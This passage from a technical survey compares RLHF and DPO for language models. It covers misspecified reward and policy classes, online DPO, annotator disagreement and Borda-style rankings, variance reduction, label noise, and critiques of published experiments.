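
Both cases use the earlier log-linear policies for C, D and E, in which a higher $s$ favours C over D. The temperature is 1 and $s$ must stay between −2 and 2.

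In Proposition 4, responses C and D have reward 12 and E has reward 0. RLHF ends at either $s = 2$ or $s = -2$, with a regularized value of 9.93. DPO on a fixed dataset stays at the uniform policy, with a value of 8. Online DPO also stays at the uniform policy under PILAF, because the pull back towards $s = 0$ is always stronger.

The reason is the curvature of the sigmoid $\sigma$. When a policy starts to favour C, C–E pairs become common and push it further towards C, because C's reward is 12 higher than E's. But the size of this push in DPO depends on the gap between two probabilities, $\sigma(12)$ and about one half, so a reward gap of 6 would give the same push to within 0.5%. Meanwhile, the C–D pairs pull the policy back because people choose C and D equally often.

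A short calculation shows when the push wins. Let C and D have reward $R$. Near the uniform policy, RLHF leaves it if $\beta < R/3$. Online DPO leaves it, under PILAF or with pairs from the current policy, if

$$\beta < \tfrac43\big(\sigma(R) - \tfrac12\big).$$

| Reward of C and D | RLHF leaves the uniform policy below | Online DPO leaves it below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $\beta = 0.033$ | $\beta = 0.033$ |
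| 1 | $\beta = 0.333$ | $\beta = 0.308$ |
| 12 | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 0.667$ |

Proposition 4 uses the last row at $\beta = 1$, where only RLHF moves. With a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier sections, online DPO also moves once sampling noise pushes it off the exact midpoint. If $s$ has no limit, online DPO settles near $s = 10$ and gets the same value as RLHF, 0.890, while DPO on a fixed dataset stays at 0.667. Fresh pairs can close the gap when preferences are less extreme than in Proposition 4, whose example needs people to prefer C to E 99.9994% of the time. Shi and colleagues summarize the proposition in their introduction by writing that online DPO cannot bridge the gap, which is too strong as a general statement.

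For Proposition 7, the rewards of C, D and E are 24, 12 and 0, and the reward class equals the implicit reward class. RLHF and DPO both train on pairs from the uniform reference policy and return $s \approx 0.76$, which has a value of 15.6. Online DPO draws pairs from the current policy and reaches the limit $s = 2$, which has a value of 20.3, the best in the class.

Here the loss comes mainly from how often each pair was compared. People prefer D to E, and a third of the original pairs between different responses compare those two. These pairs push $s$ down, since this policy class can favour D over E only by disfavouring C. As the policy moves towards C, it rarely produces D and E together, and at $s = 2$ such pairs make up only 1.6% of the fresh ones. All the others push $s$ up. The rewards are too large for Theorem 2 to apply, but the curvature doesn't matter because little opposes the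 push towards a higher $s$.

Theorem 2 covers small reward errors, for which fresh pairs correct both the frequencies and the curvature. When the errors are large, fresh pairs still correct the frequencies, which is enough in Proposition 7 but not in Proposition 4.

The comparison in Proposition 7 also gives online DPO a data advantage, since people label new pairs for it while RLHF uses only the old ones. If the reward model were trained on the same new pairs, the agreement result for equal classes would apply and the two methods would reach the same policy.

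### Reweighting old pairs for a reward model

The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, described earlier, gives RLHF a similar correction without new labels. In expectation, the weighted old pairs give the same loss as fresh pairs from the current policy. In the example for Proposition 7, RLHF with this correction would therefore also reach $s = 2$. The weights make the fit less precise, because a few pairs come to dominate it. At $s = 2$, the three kinds of pairs have relative weights of 1, 7.4 and 0.14, and the effective size of the weighted dataset is about 44% of its nominal size. The weights can vary far more for long responses. If the current policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the weight of that response alone is about 14,000.

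Ackermann and colleagues note one limitation, that the method needs the starting model's probability for every response in the comparison data. This matters most for the datasets with the worst frequency bias. If a developer reuses pairs from other models, as in the S–U dataset, the weights correct for a sampling distribution that did not produce the data, and the imbalance remains. If nobody compared T with anything, no weight can supply the missing comparisons.

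## What if people's choices do not follow the assumed preference model?

Every example so far assumed that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with one true reward. A larger model class can include that reward if a smaller one lacks it, but it doesn't help if the preference model itself is wrong, because the choices then don't come from a single reward. This can happen when annotators disagree, when a population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or when some labels are mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) groups such problems under the name hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but the model doesn't receive, such as who made the comparison.

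### Two groups who disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B by a reward difference of 1, and the other 30% prefer B to A by a difference of 4. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own reward. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.517.$$

Maximum likelihood matches this share with a reward difference of $\log(0.517/0.483) \approx 0.069$ in favour of A. The average of the individual reward differences is $0.7\times 1 - 0.3\times 4 = -0.5$, in favour of B. The table varies how strongly the minority prefers B:

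| Minority's preference for B | Average reward of A minus B | Share choosing A | Fitted reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.191 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 51.7% | 0.069 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |

The logistic function is nearly flat at large differences, so a minority that already chooses B 98% of the time can barely lower A's share any further by preferring B more strongly.

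RLHF and DPO maximize the same likelihood, and the proof that equal classes give equal policies does not use the true reward, so both methods make this error. With a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 0.1$ and a minority preference of 4, both answer A 67% of the time. The best policy for the average reward answers A less than 1% of the time. If we set the average reward of B to 0, the regularized value is −0.338 for RLHF and DPO, −0.25 for the reference policy and −0.069 for the best policy.

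The comparisons alone can't reveal this error. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.069 would produce the same choices, yet its best policy favours A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any algorithm that learns a utility function from such comparisons, there is a population for which it ranks responses differently from the average utility. Asking each person twice would help. If people answer independently each time, their two answers agree 71% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the uniform one.

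The average reward is a reasonable benchmark, but adopting it is a value judgment. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, gives a ranking that doesn't depend on how each group's reward is shifted. The paper gives each person equal weight. But the Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, and a person who chooses consistently doesn't necessarily care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

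### Ranking by win rate

With more than two responses, the fitted reward follows a simple rule. Suppose people compare all pairs equally often and the reward class is unrestricted. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero for each response $y$ gives

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y').$$

The left side increases with $\hat r(y)$, and the right side is the response's average win rate times the number of responses. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for reward models, and Shirali and colleagues adapt the result to DPO's implicit reward.

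Win rates can favour a response that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary beats each of the other two 50.3% of the time, and those two tie with each other. A single reward that scores the medium summary 0.013 above the others fits all three pairs exactly, so held-out comparisons would not show a problem. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, both methods produce the medium summary 36% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward produces it about 2% of the time.

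The result also depends on which responses people compared, even with unlimited data and unrestricted model classes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of equal size assigns them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response first when the third makes up 4%.

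Cycles have a similar effect. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses in the orders 1–2–3, 2–3–1 and 3–1–2, with rewards of 8, 4 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. The population then chooses 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, each 65% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward is the same for every response, which is correct because each has an average reward of 4. But if nobody compares 3 with 1, the fitted reward for response 1 is 0.64 higher than for response 2 and 1.28 higher than for response 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimizing this reward would turn a uniform reference policy into one that gives response 1 more than 99% of the time. The change would incur a penalty without raising the average reward.

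Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across responses and their distribution meets a mild condition. Random variation in taste satisfies the i.i.d. requirement, but a minority that cares intensely about one particular response violates it.

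### How much average utility can the methods lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the damage. Each person gives every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $k$ sets how consistently people choose. The distortion of a method is the largest possible ratio between the best attainable average utility and the average utility of the policy that the method learns from unlimited comparisons. If each person provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

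$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many responses. At $k = 4.6$, where a person picks their worst response over their best one 1% of the time, this is about 2.3.

RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this analysis. Without a limit on the KL divergence, their distortion is at most about 5.5 at $k = 4.6$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $k$. For example, suppose there are three responses, L, M and N, and $k = 4.6$. For 96% of people, L has a utility of 0.217, M has 0 and N has 1. For the other 4%, M has a utility of 1, and L and N have 0. The reference policy divides almost all its probability between L and M, but nearly every comparison in the dataset involves N.

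M beats N 4.9% of the time because of the minority, and L beats N 4.6% of the time, so the fitted reward is slightly higher for M than for L. Because the KL limit keeps the policy away from N, RLHF moves the policy to M. M has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.209 for L, and 70% of people would choose L over M if asked.

This failure occurs only when the dataset is very different from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can get when the pairs come from the reference policy.

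Part of the loss comes from fitting a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback does not fit a reward. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy within the KL limit. In the example, it would use the L–M comparisons directly and choose L. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the lower bound above.

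### What RLHF can still do differently

RLHF and DPO can still differ when their model classes differ, but the earlier rules for which one does better no longer apply, because they assume Bradley–Terry choices. In the two-group example, if the reward model could express only constants, RLHF would stay at the reference policy, with a value of −0.25. DPO with an unrestricted policy would do worse, at −0.338.

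A more useful difference appears when developers know which group each label came from. RLHF can fit one reward model per group, average their scores and optimize a single policy against the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO-style methods have no equally good option, because even when every group labels every pair, a direct loss that leads to the right policy can use only the pairs on which all groups agree. They offer an approximate correction to DPO that needs only two labels from the same person, but conclude that getting the right policy while using data efficiently requires separate reward models, which require more training and storage.

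A separate reward model can also represent uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. Their dataset mixed comparisons judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. The rate was 20.3% or 13.4% for the distributional models, depending on the type of distribution, when the researchers scored each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to about 66%. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

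### Reducing variance with a known reference policy

A wrong preference model also makes the estimate noisier. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which works with either two-stage RLHF or direct preference optimization.

VRPO first trains an auxiliary model to predict people's choices. This model can be larger than the main one, or drop the assumption that choices depend on a difference in rewards. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the usual loss on a labelled pair and $\bar\ell_\theta$ the loss on a pair averaged over the auxiliary model's predicted labels. VRPO minimizes

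$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell_\theta(y_i,y_i',z_i) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_i,y_i')\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y,y')\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the label. The last term requires fresh pairs from the reference policy but no new human labels. If the original pairs also came from that policy, the two added terms cancel on average, and VRPO has the same target as the ordinary loss.

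The earlier example with responses C, D and E, whose true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, shows where VRPO's gain comes from. The C–E and D–E pairs push the linear reward's one parameter $w$ in opposite directions. By chance, a finite sample contains too many of one kind, which shifts $w$. VRPO corrects this because the reference policy determines how common each pair should be. With a perfect auxiliary model, it would cut the variance of $w$ by about 7%. The other 93% comes from randomness in the choices. If the reward model were correct, the average push from each kind of pair would be zero at the optimum, and VRPO would have nothing to remove.

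Theorem 5.2, the general result, assumes a known reference policy, a smooth loss with a well-behaved minimum, and an auxiliary model whose error vanishes as the data grow. Under these assumptions, VRPO's estimate has lower variance than the ordinary one whenever the average push differs between pairs. The bias from limited data is of order $1/n$ for both estimates, which is negligible next to the standard error, so VRPO's lower mean squared error comes from its lower variance. The bias from the wrong preference model remains, because both estimates approach the same wrong target.

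Theorem 5.3 shows that the lower variance leads to a better policy, but it also assumes that this target maximizes the expected true reward within the class. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive, and misspecification often breaks it. With a log-linear policy over C, D and E, the DPO loss is lowest at the uniform policy, which has the lowest expected reward in the class. Any noise that moves the policy away from it raises the expected reward, so reducing the noise would lower the average reward. The paper also sketches a version without the assumption, but its proof assumes that a smaller variance shrinks an extra bias term, which isn't true in general.

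The gains in the experiments were larger than the theory explains. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's about 80% of the time. The reference policy there was not strictly known, so the researchers estimated it by training a model on the dataset's responses. On summarization the improvement was modest. When they applied the correction to two-stage RLHF on the dialogue task, the corrected version won 48% to 64% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO also beat DPO on simulated labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model, where the theory predicts no gain. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO fitted those preferences poorly.

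### Does label noise hurt DPO more than RLHF?

Let $\gamma$ measure how far people's choice probabilities depart from the Bradley–Terry model. In Theorem 3.7 of the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that DPO loses value of at least order $\gamma$, while RLHF loses at most order $\gamma^2$.

The argument for DPO considers labels that are coin tosses with probability $\gamma$. DPO fits the corrupted probabilities, so its implicit reward differences $\Delta\hat r$ satisfy, when a single reward can match them all,

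$$\sigma(\Delta\hat r) = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(\Delta r^\star) + \frac{\gamma}{2},$$

which makes them wrong by an amount of order $\gamma$. For RLHF, the thesis assumes that the reward class contains a function within order $\gamma^2$ of the true reward, and concludes that the fitted reward absorbs the error.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because maximum likelihood need not select the accurate function. If the class contains every reward function, including $r^\star$, the assumption holds with no error, but RLHF's reward stage still fits the same corrupted labels with the same loss as DPO and solves the same equation. Guo justifies the assumption by making the reward network wider, but a wider network can also fit the corrupted probabilities more closely.

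The two-response example from the first section gives the size of the loss. A has reward 1, B has reward 0, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. RLHF and DPO return the same policy:

| $\gamma$ | Fitted reward gap | Probability of A | Expected reward lost | Regularized value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 37.7% | 0.027 | 0.0016 |
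| 0.2 | 0.776 | 35.2% | 0.053 | 0.0058 |

The losses are relative to the optimal regularized policy. Doubling $\gamma$ roughly doubles the loss of expected reward and roughly quadruples the loss of regularized value. Both rates in the theorem therefore appear here, but the rate depends on how value is measured rather than on the method.

A developer who knows $\gamma$ could include the coin tosses in the likelihood and recover the true gap of 1. That correction works equally well in the DPO loss, and the thesis cites a robust version of DPO based on an explicit noise model.

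Guo's simulations do favour RLHF. With a reward model of width 4,096, RLHF's expected reward falls from 0.942 without noise to 0.886 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.841 at $\gamma = 0.2$, while DPO's falls from 0.944 to 0.824 and 0.734. RLHF loses about half as much as DPO, so something in the simulated setup makes it less sensitive to the noise, though the cause can't be identified from the theorem's argument. But RLHF's loss nearly doubles when $\gamma$ doubles, from 0.056 to 0.101, whereas a loss of order $\gamma^2$ would have quadrupled to about 0.22.

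## Do experiments that weaken one model at a time agree with the theory?

The results on misspecified model classes assume that both methods learn from the same unlimited comparisons and reach their exact optimum. An experiment can come close to the first condition by using an existing reward model in place of human judges, since it can label any number of pairs. Shi and colleagues ran such experiments with a small language model, weakening the reward model, the policy or both, and report that every outcome fits their propositions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the two methods did not learn from the same labels.

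### Four conditions in GPT-2 Large

The language model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, and used the result as the starting policy. The true reward was an existing GPT-2 Large model that scores how harmless a response is. They trained on 10,000 prompts, kept 2,000 for evaluation, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

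The experiments all compared RLHF with online DPO. For a correct reward class, they skipped the reward stage and gave RLHF the true reward. For a weak one, they added a scoring layer to the starting model and trained only that layer and the last block (one of the stacked units that make up the network). To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks.

| Reward model | Policy | Theory at the optimum | Reported result |
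|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | All blocks trained | Tie | RLHF pulls ahead as the rewards are scaled up |
| True reward | First half frozen | RLHF at least as good | RLHF better |
| Last block and scoring layer trained | All blocks trained | DPO at least as good | DPO better |
| Last block and scoring layer trained | First half frozen | Either can win | DPO better |

The last row isn't evidence for or against the theory, because the theory is consistent with either method winning there. Shi and colleagues attribute RLHF's loss to a reward model that was too weak.

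### Two losses on the same pairs

The policy stage in these runs was not PPO. For stability, the researchers drew pairs from the current policy and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r_\theta\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward that RLHF has, $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses. This is a sound replacement. By the covariance argument used earlier for the loss that matters to the policy, its gradient is exactly $-4\beta$ times the gradient of the regularized value, whatever the policy class.

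Online DPO also drew its pairs from the current policy. It was trained on the exact preference probability for each pair under the true reward instead of a sampled choice, so it followed the maximum-likelihood gradient given earlier, which weights each pair by $\sigma(\Delta r^\star) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)$.

When RLHF has the true reward, the two runs therefore differ only in whether the reward differences pass through the logistic function. The first two rows of the table test the effect of that function's curvature. They don't test the other way DPO can go wrong, which is training on a fixed dataset that compares the wrong pairs too often, so they are relevant to Proposition 4, which is about online DPO, but not to Proposition 3.

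In the first row, the researchers multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. Take two responses whose rewards differ by 1 before scaling. At the start of training their implicit rewards are equal, and the pair enters the two gradients with these weights:

| Reward scale | RLHF | Online DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.099 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.231 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 0.482 | 16.6 |

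An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would mostly cancel the overall difference in size, but not the difference in how the two methods weight pairs. At scale 4, RLHF puts four times as much weight on a pair with an unscaled gap of 1 as on a pair with a gap of 0.25, while DPO puts only about twice as much. The direction of the result fits Theorem 2, in which the mismatch between the two gradients can grow with the size of the rewards.

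This experiment fits the predicted tie less well. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, both losses have the same minimum at every scale, so a gap at the end of training means that training stopped early or that the class does not contain the optimum. Both are likely at scale 4. The temperature was apparently 0.1, so the optimal policy should raise the relative probability of a response by a factor of $e^{40}$, about $2\times10^{17}$, if it scores 1 higher than another before scaling. The researchers trained for three iterations of two passes over the data, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is unlikely to produce such a policy. The experiment probably measures which loss improves the policy faster.

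This also complicates the second row. RLHF beat online DPO at a reward scale of 1 when half the policy was frozen, but it may already have been ahead at that scale with every block trainable. It would be more informative to know how much the gap grows when the blocks are frozen, but the paper discusses only the direction of each difference.

A smaller problem is that Theorem 2 and Proposition 4 assume PILAF sampling, but the runs drew both responses from the current policy, on the ground that the two samplers are very close at $\beta = 0.1$. One of PILAF's distributions is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$, which equals $\pi_\theta\,e^{\hat r_\theta}$.

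How close this is to $\pi_\theta$ depends on the size of the implicit rewards, and a small $\beta$ does not guarantee a close match. If two implicit rewards differ by 4, the factor changes the responses' relative frequency 55-fold. The approximation is good early in training and gets worse as the policy learns a large reward.

### Where the weak reward model got its labels

The rows with a weak reward model have a more serious flaw. The appendix describes a DPO loss that the researchers computed from the true reward, pair by pair. The weak reward model learned from a part of PKU-SafeRLHF whose labels mark the safer response in each pair. RLHF and DPO therefore differed in four ways at once:

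| | RLHF's reward model | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable part | Scoring layer and last block | Whole policy, or its second half |
| Source of the labels | The dataset's safety labels | The true reward |
| Form of the labels | One choice per pair | Exact probability |
| Pairs | Fixed, from the dataset | Fresh, from the current policy |

Proposition 5 concerns only the first of these, because it compares two classes that learn from the same comparisons. In the experiment, RLHF would probably have lost even with every layer of the reward model trainable, because a few thousand safety labels are not enough to determine another model's harmlessness scores, and DPO had those scores. We would expect a policy trained on the true reward to beat one trained on an estimate of it, so the result doesn't show that the frozen layers caused the difference.

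The same setup would allow a clean test of the theory. The true reward is itself a GPT-2 Large model, so a fully trainable reward model of that size should be able to express it. One could label a fixed set of pairs with the true reward, train DPO on them, and fit several reward models to the same pairs with more and more blocks trainable. If the theory is right, DPO's lead should shrink towards zero as more of the reward model's blocks become trainable.

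### Fewer comparisons

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues varied the amount of data. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labeled in one case for the better response and in the other for the safer one. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. With fewer comparisons, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

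The paper presents this as support for Theorem 10, its result on sparse rewards. But the gap described in that theorem disappears with plain maximum likelihood, which the experiment used to train its reward models. Their advantage must have another source, such as the difference between scoring a whole response and adding up log ratios token by token.

Training settings may also have contributed. Both methods used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and the researchers say they did not tune the settings extensively. Swamy and colleagues, who spent a lot of time tuning DPO on a summarization task, settled on $3\times10^{-7}$ for DPO and ten times as much for reward models, and found that the low rate made DPO much better. Using the same rate for both methods may therefore not be a fair comparison.

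### The same network and the same comparisons

In the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues, the reward model and the DPO policy learned from the same comparisons, which avoids the problem with the labels. The researchers used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of forum posts. GPT-4o judged the final summaries.

Their "online DPO" differs from the version in the GPT-2 experiments. It is a round of DPO like the one described earlier, with labels from a reward model fitted to the original human comparisons, so it amounts to two-stage RLHF with DPO as the optimizer. It beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate.

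Ordinary DPO with a second pass over the data took as many gradient steps as DPO followed by an online round but did worse, so the extra steps alone don't explain the gain. The online round also improved the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the human choices with the KL penalty, so the gain doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

Shi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that online DPO can't improve much on DPO when the policy class is wrong. One result seems to support this, since an online round from the starting model roughly matched ordinary DPO when GPT-4o labelled pairs that all came from that model. Swamy and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the round only relabelled similar summaries with a copy of GPT-4o's judgment. An online round that started from the DPO policy still raised the win rate.

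One experiment tested how large a reward model has to be by pairing reward models and policies of different sizes and measuring the results of best-of-N sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement. This agrees with the argument that rewards are easier to express than policies, but the same result would occur if all three reward models were equally wrong. The experiment also can't show how large a policy has to be, because best-of-N sampling trains no policy.

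The researchers then trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, and the lead of 10 to 12 points stayed roughly constant. If the lead came from estimation error inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, it should have widened with less data, although a win rate is only a rough measure of lost value. A wrong policy class, as in Proposition 3, would produce a lead that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on estimation. They suggest that the reward model becomes more complicated as the data grow but always stays simpler than its optimal policy, and that the lead would vanish with far more comparisons than they had. The dataset is too small to show which explanation is right.

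Two further experiments changed the task so that writing a good summary would be no harder than recognizing one. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave the policy almost no later tokens to plan for. The online round gained only about 1 point. GPT-4o supplied the labels, but the change of judge doesn't explain the result, because an online round had also helped on full-length summaries labeled by GPT-4o. The gain may instead be small because two-word summaries leave less room for improvement.

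In the second experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human reference summary in the same order. The online round did not raise the score, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve. The researchers reason that a model able to compute this reward must know the reference summary and could therefore write it out. However, the reward model never sees the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may have been poor, which would also explain the lack of gain. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

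### Explicit and implicit rewards on new data

The token-by-token form of the implicit reward is the subject of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They compared explicit reward models, which apply a scoring layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, with the implicit rewards of DPO. Both kinds started from the same six models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used the same comparisons and the same loss. The training data were either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. The table shows the percentage of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly:

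| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Shi and colleagues cite these figures to support their claim that DPO learns the reward less well. Three of the six rows agree, but the third row shows a 10-point difference in the opposite direction. After chat training, the explicit models ranked one set of mathematical solutions with 51.3% accuracy, close to chance, while the implicit rewards reached 73.7%. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

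Their explanation for the explicit models' advantage is that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in the training data. Suppose that responses are one token long and that training adjusts only the last layer, which holds a vector $u_a$ for each token $a$. If $h$ is the network's representation of the prompt, the implicit rewards of two tokens differ by

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \beta\,\big[(u_a - u_b) - (u_a^0 - u_b^0)\big]^\top h,$$

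where $u^0$ are the starting vectors. A comparison in which "yes" beats "no" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The difference between "certainly" and "nope" stays at zero however long training lasts, so the implicit reward ranks such pairs no better than a coin toss. An explicit reward model adjusts a single scoring vector, which moves towards the representation of "yes" and away from that of "no". If "certainly" has a representation similar to that of "yes", its score rises too. Theorem 2 of the paper proves both statements for one-token responses and a frozen network.

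In longer responses, the implicit reward can make worse errors. Raising the probability of "yes" at one position in a sentence takes probability from every other word that could appear there, including "certainly". The researchers trained models on statements of agreement and disagreement and tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

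They also tested the idea that implicit rewards do worse because a policy has to learn to generate as well as to check. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of cycles, one valid and one invalid. On new pairs, the implicit reward scored the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the policy it was derived from never produced a valid cycle.

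The accompanying theorem shows why this is possible. Even if an implicit reward scores every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the probability of a correct response may rise by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the starting model is right once in a trillion attempts and $\delta = \beta$, the trained model is right at most about 2.7 times in a trillion.

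This counts against one version of the generation–verification argument, which holds that the need to generate makes an implicit reward rank less accurately. It leaves open whether the need to generate makes DPO's policies worse, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. A policy can rank cycles well by lowering the probability of each step between unconnected points, without looking ahead to the rest of the route. The optimal policy has to look ahead, because it must favour openings that can still be completed.

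The experiments also provide little evidence about model classes that are too small. Both kinds of reward model fitted more than 99% of their training comparisons, so both had enough capacity for that data. The two kinds differ in which of the many fitting functions training finds, as in the earlier two-colour example, where each method had its own default when the data did not determine the answer.

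### What the experiments hold fixed

None of the three groups varied the capacity of the reward model and of the policy while training both methods on the same comparisons. The GPT-2 runs varied capacity but changed the labels at the same time. The Pythia and UltraFeedback experiments used the same data for both methods but trained every layer, and the UltraFeedback experiments trained no policies on the rewards they measured. Gopalan and colleagues froze different numbers of layers on the same data, but they compared AuxDPO with DPO and not with RLHF. All the models have at most 8 billion parameters.

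The experiments also never combined a restricted policy with different mixes of compared pairs, the setting where the theory makes its most distinctive prediction. With a restricted policy, DPO's result should change when the mix changes, while RLHF with a good enough reward model should return nearly the same policy for every mix. The GPT-2 runs could not have detected this because online DPO drew its own pairs.

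## Which gaps seen in language-model training do the results explain?

Researchers had compared PPO with DPO on language models for three years before the theory of the four cases was complete. Shi and colleagues revisit several of these comparisons and match each to one of their propositions. No one measured in these comparisons whether the reward class contained the true reward or whether the policy class contained the optimal policy.

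### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

The earliest tests favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues took GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained to summarize forum posts, and trained it further with each method on human comparisons of summaries. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which were not in the training data for either method, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

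When GPT-4 judged summaries from DPO and PPO, its prompt could change which method came out ahead. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, under which it favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time.

Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to a weak reward model, which they say started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. But the reward model they describe comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which the models continued film reviews in a positive tone. The policy there was also GPT-2 Large, so the reward model was not the smaller of the two. Three passes may also have been enough, since the researchers kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons.

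The film-review experiment also shows that errors in the reward model can't fully explain DPO's lead over PPO. Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO directly on the true reward, which was the output of a sentiment classifier, and DPO still earned more reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. If PPO had solved the policy stage exactly, no policy in the class could have earned more reward at the same KL divergence, so PPO must have stopped short of its optimum. Rafailov and colleagues suggest this happened because PPO's gradients can become very noisy without a good estimate of the normalizing term $\beta\log Z$.

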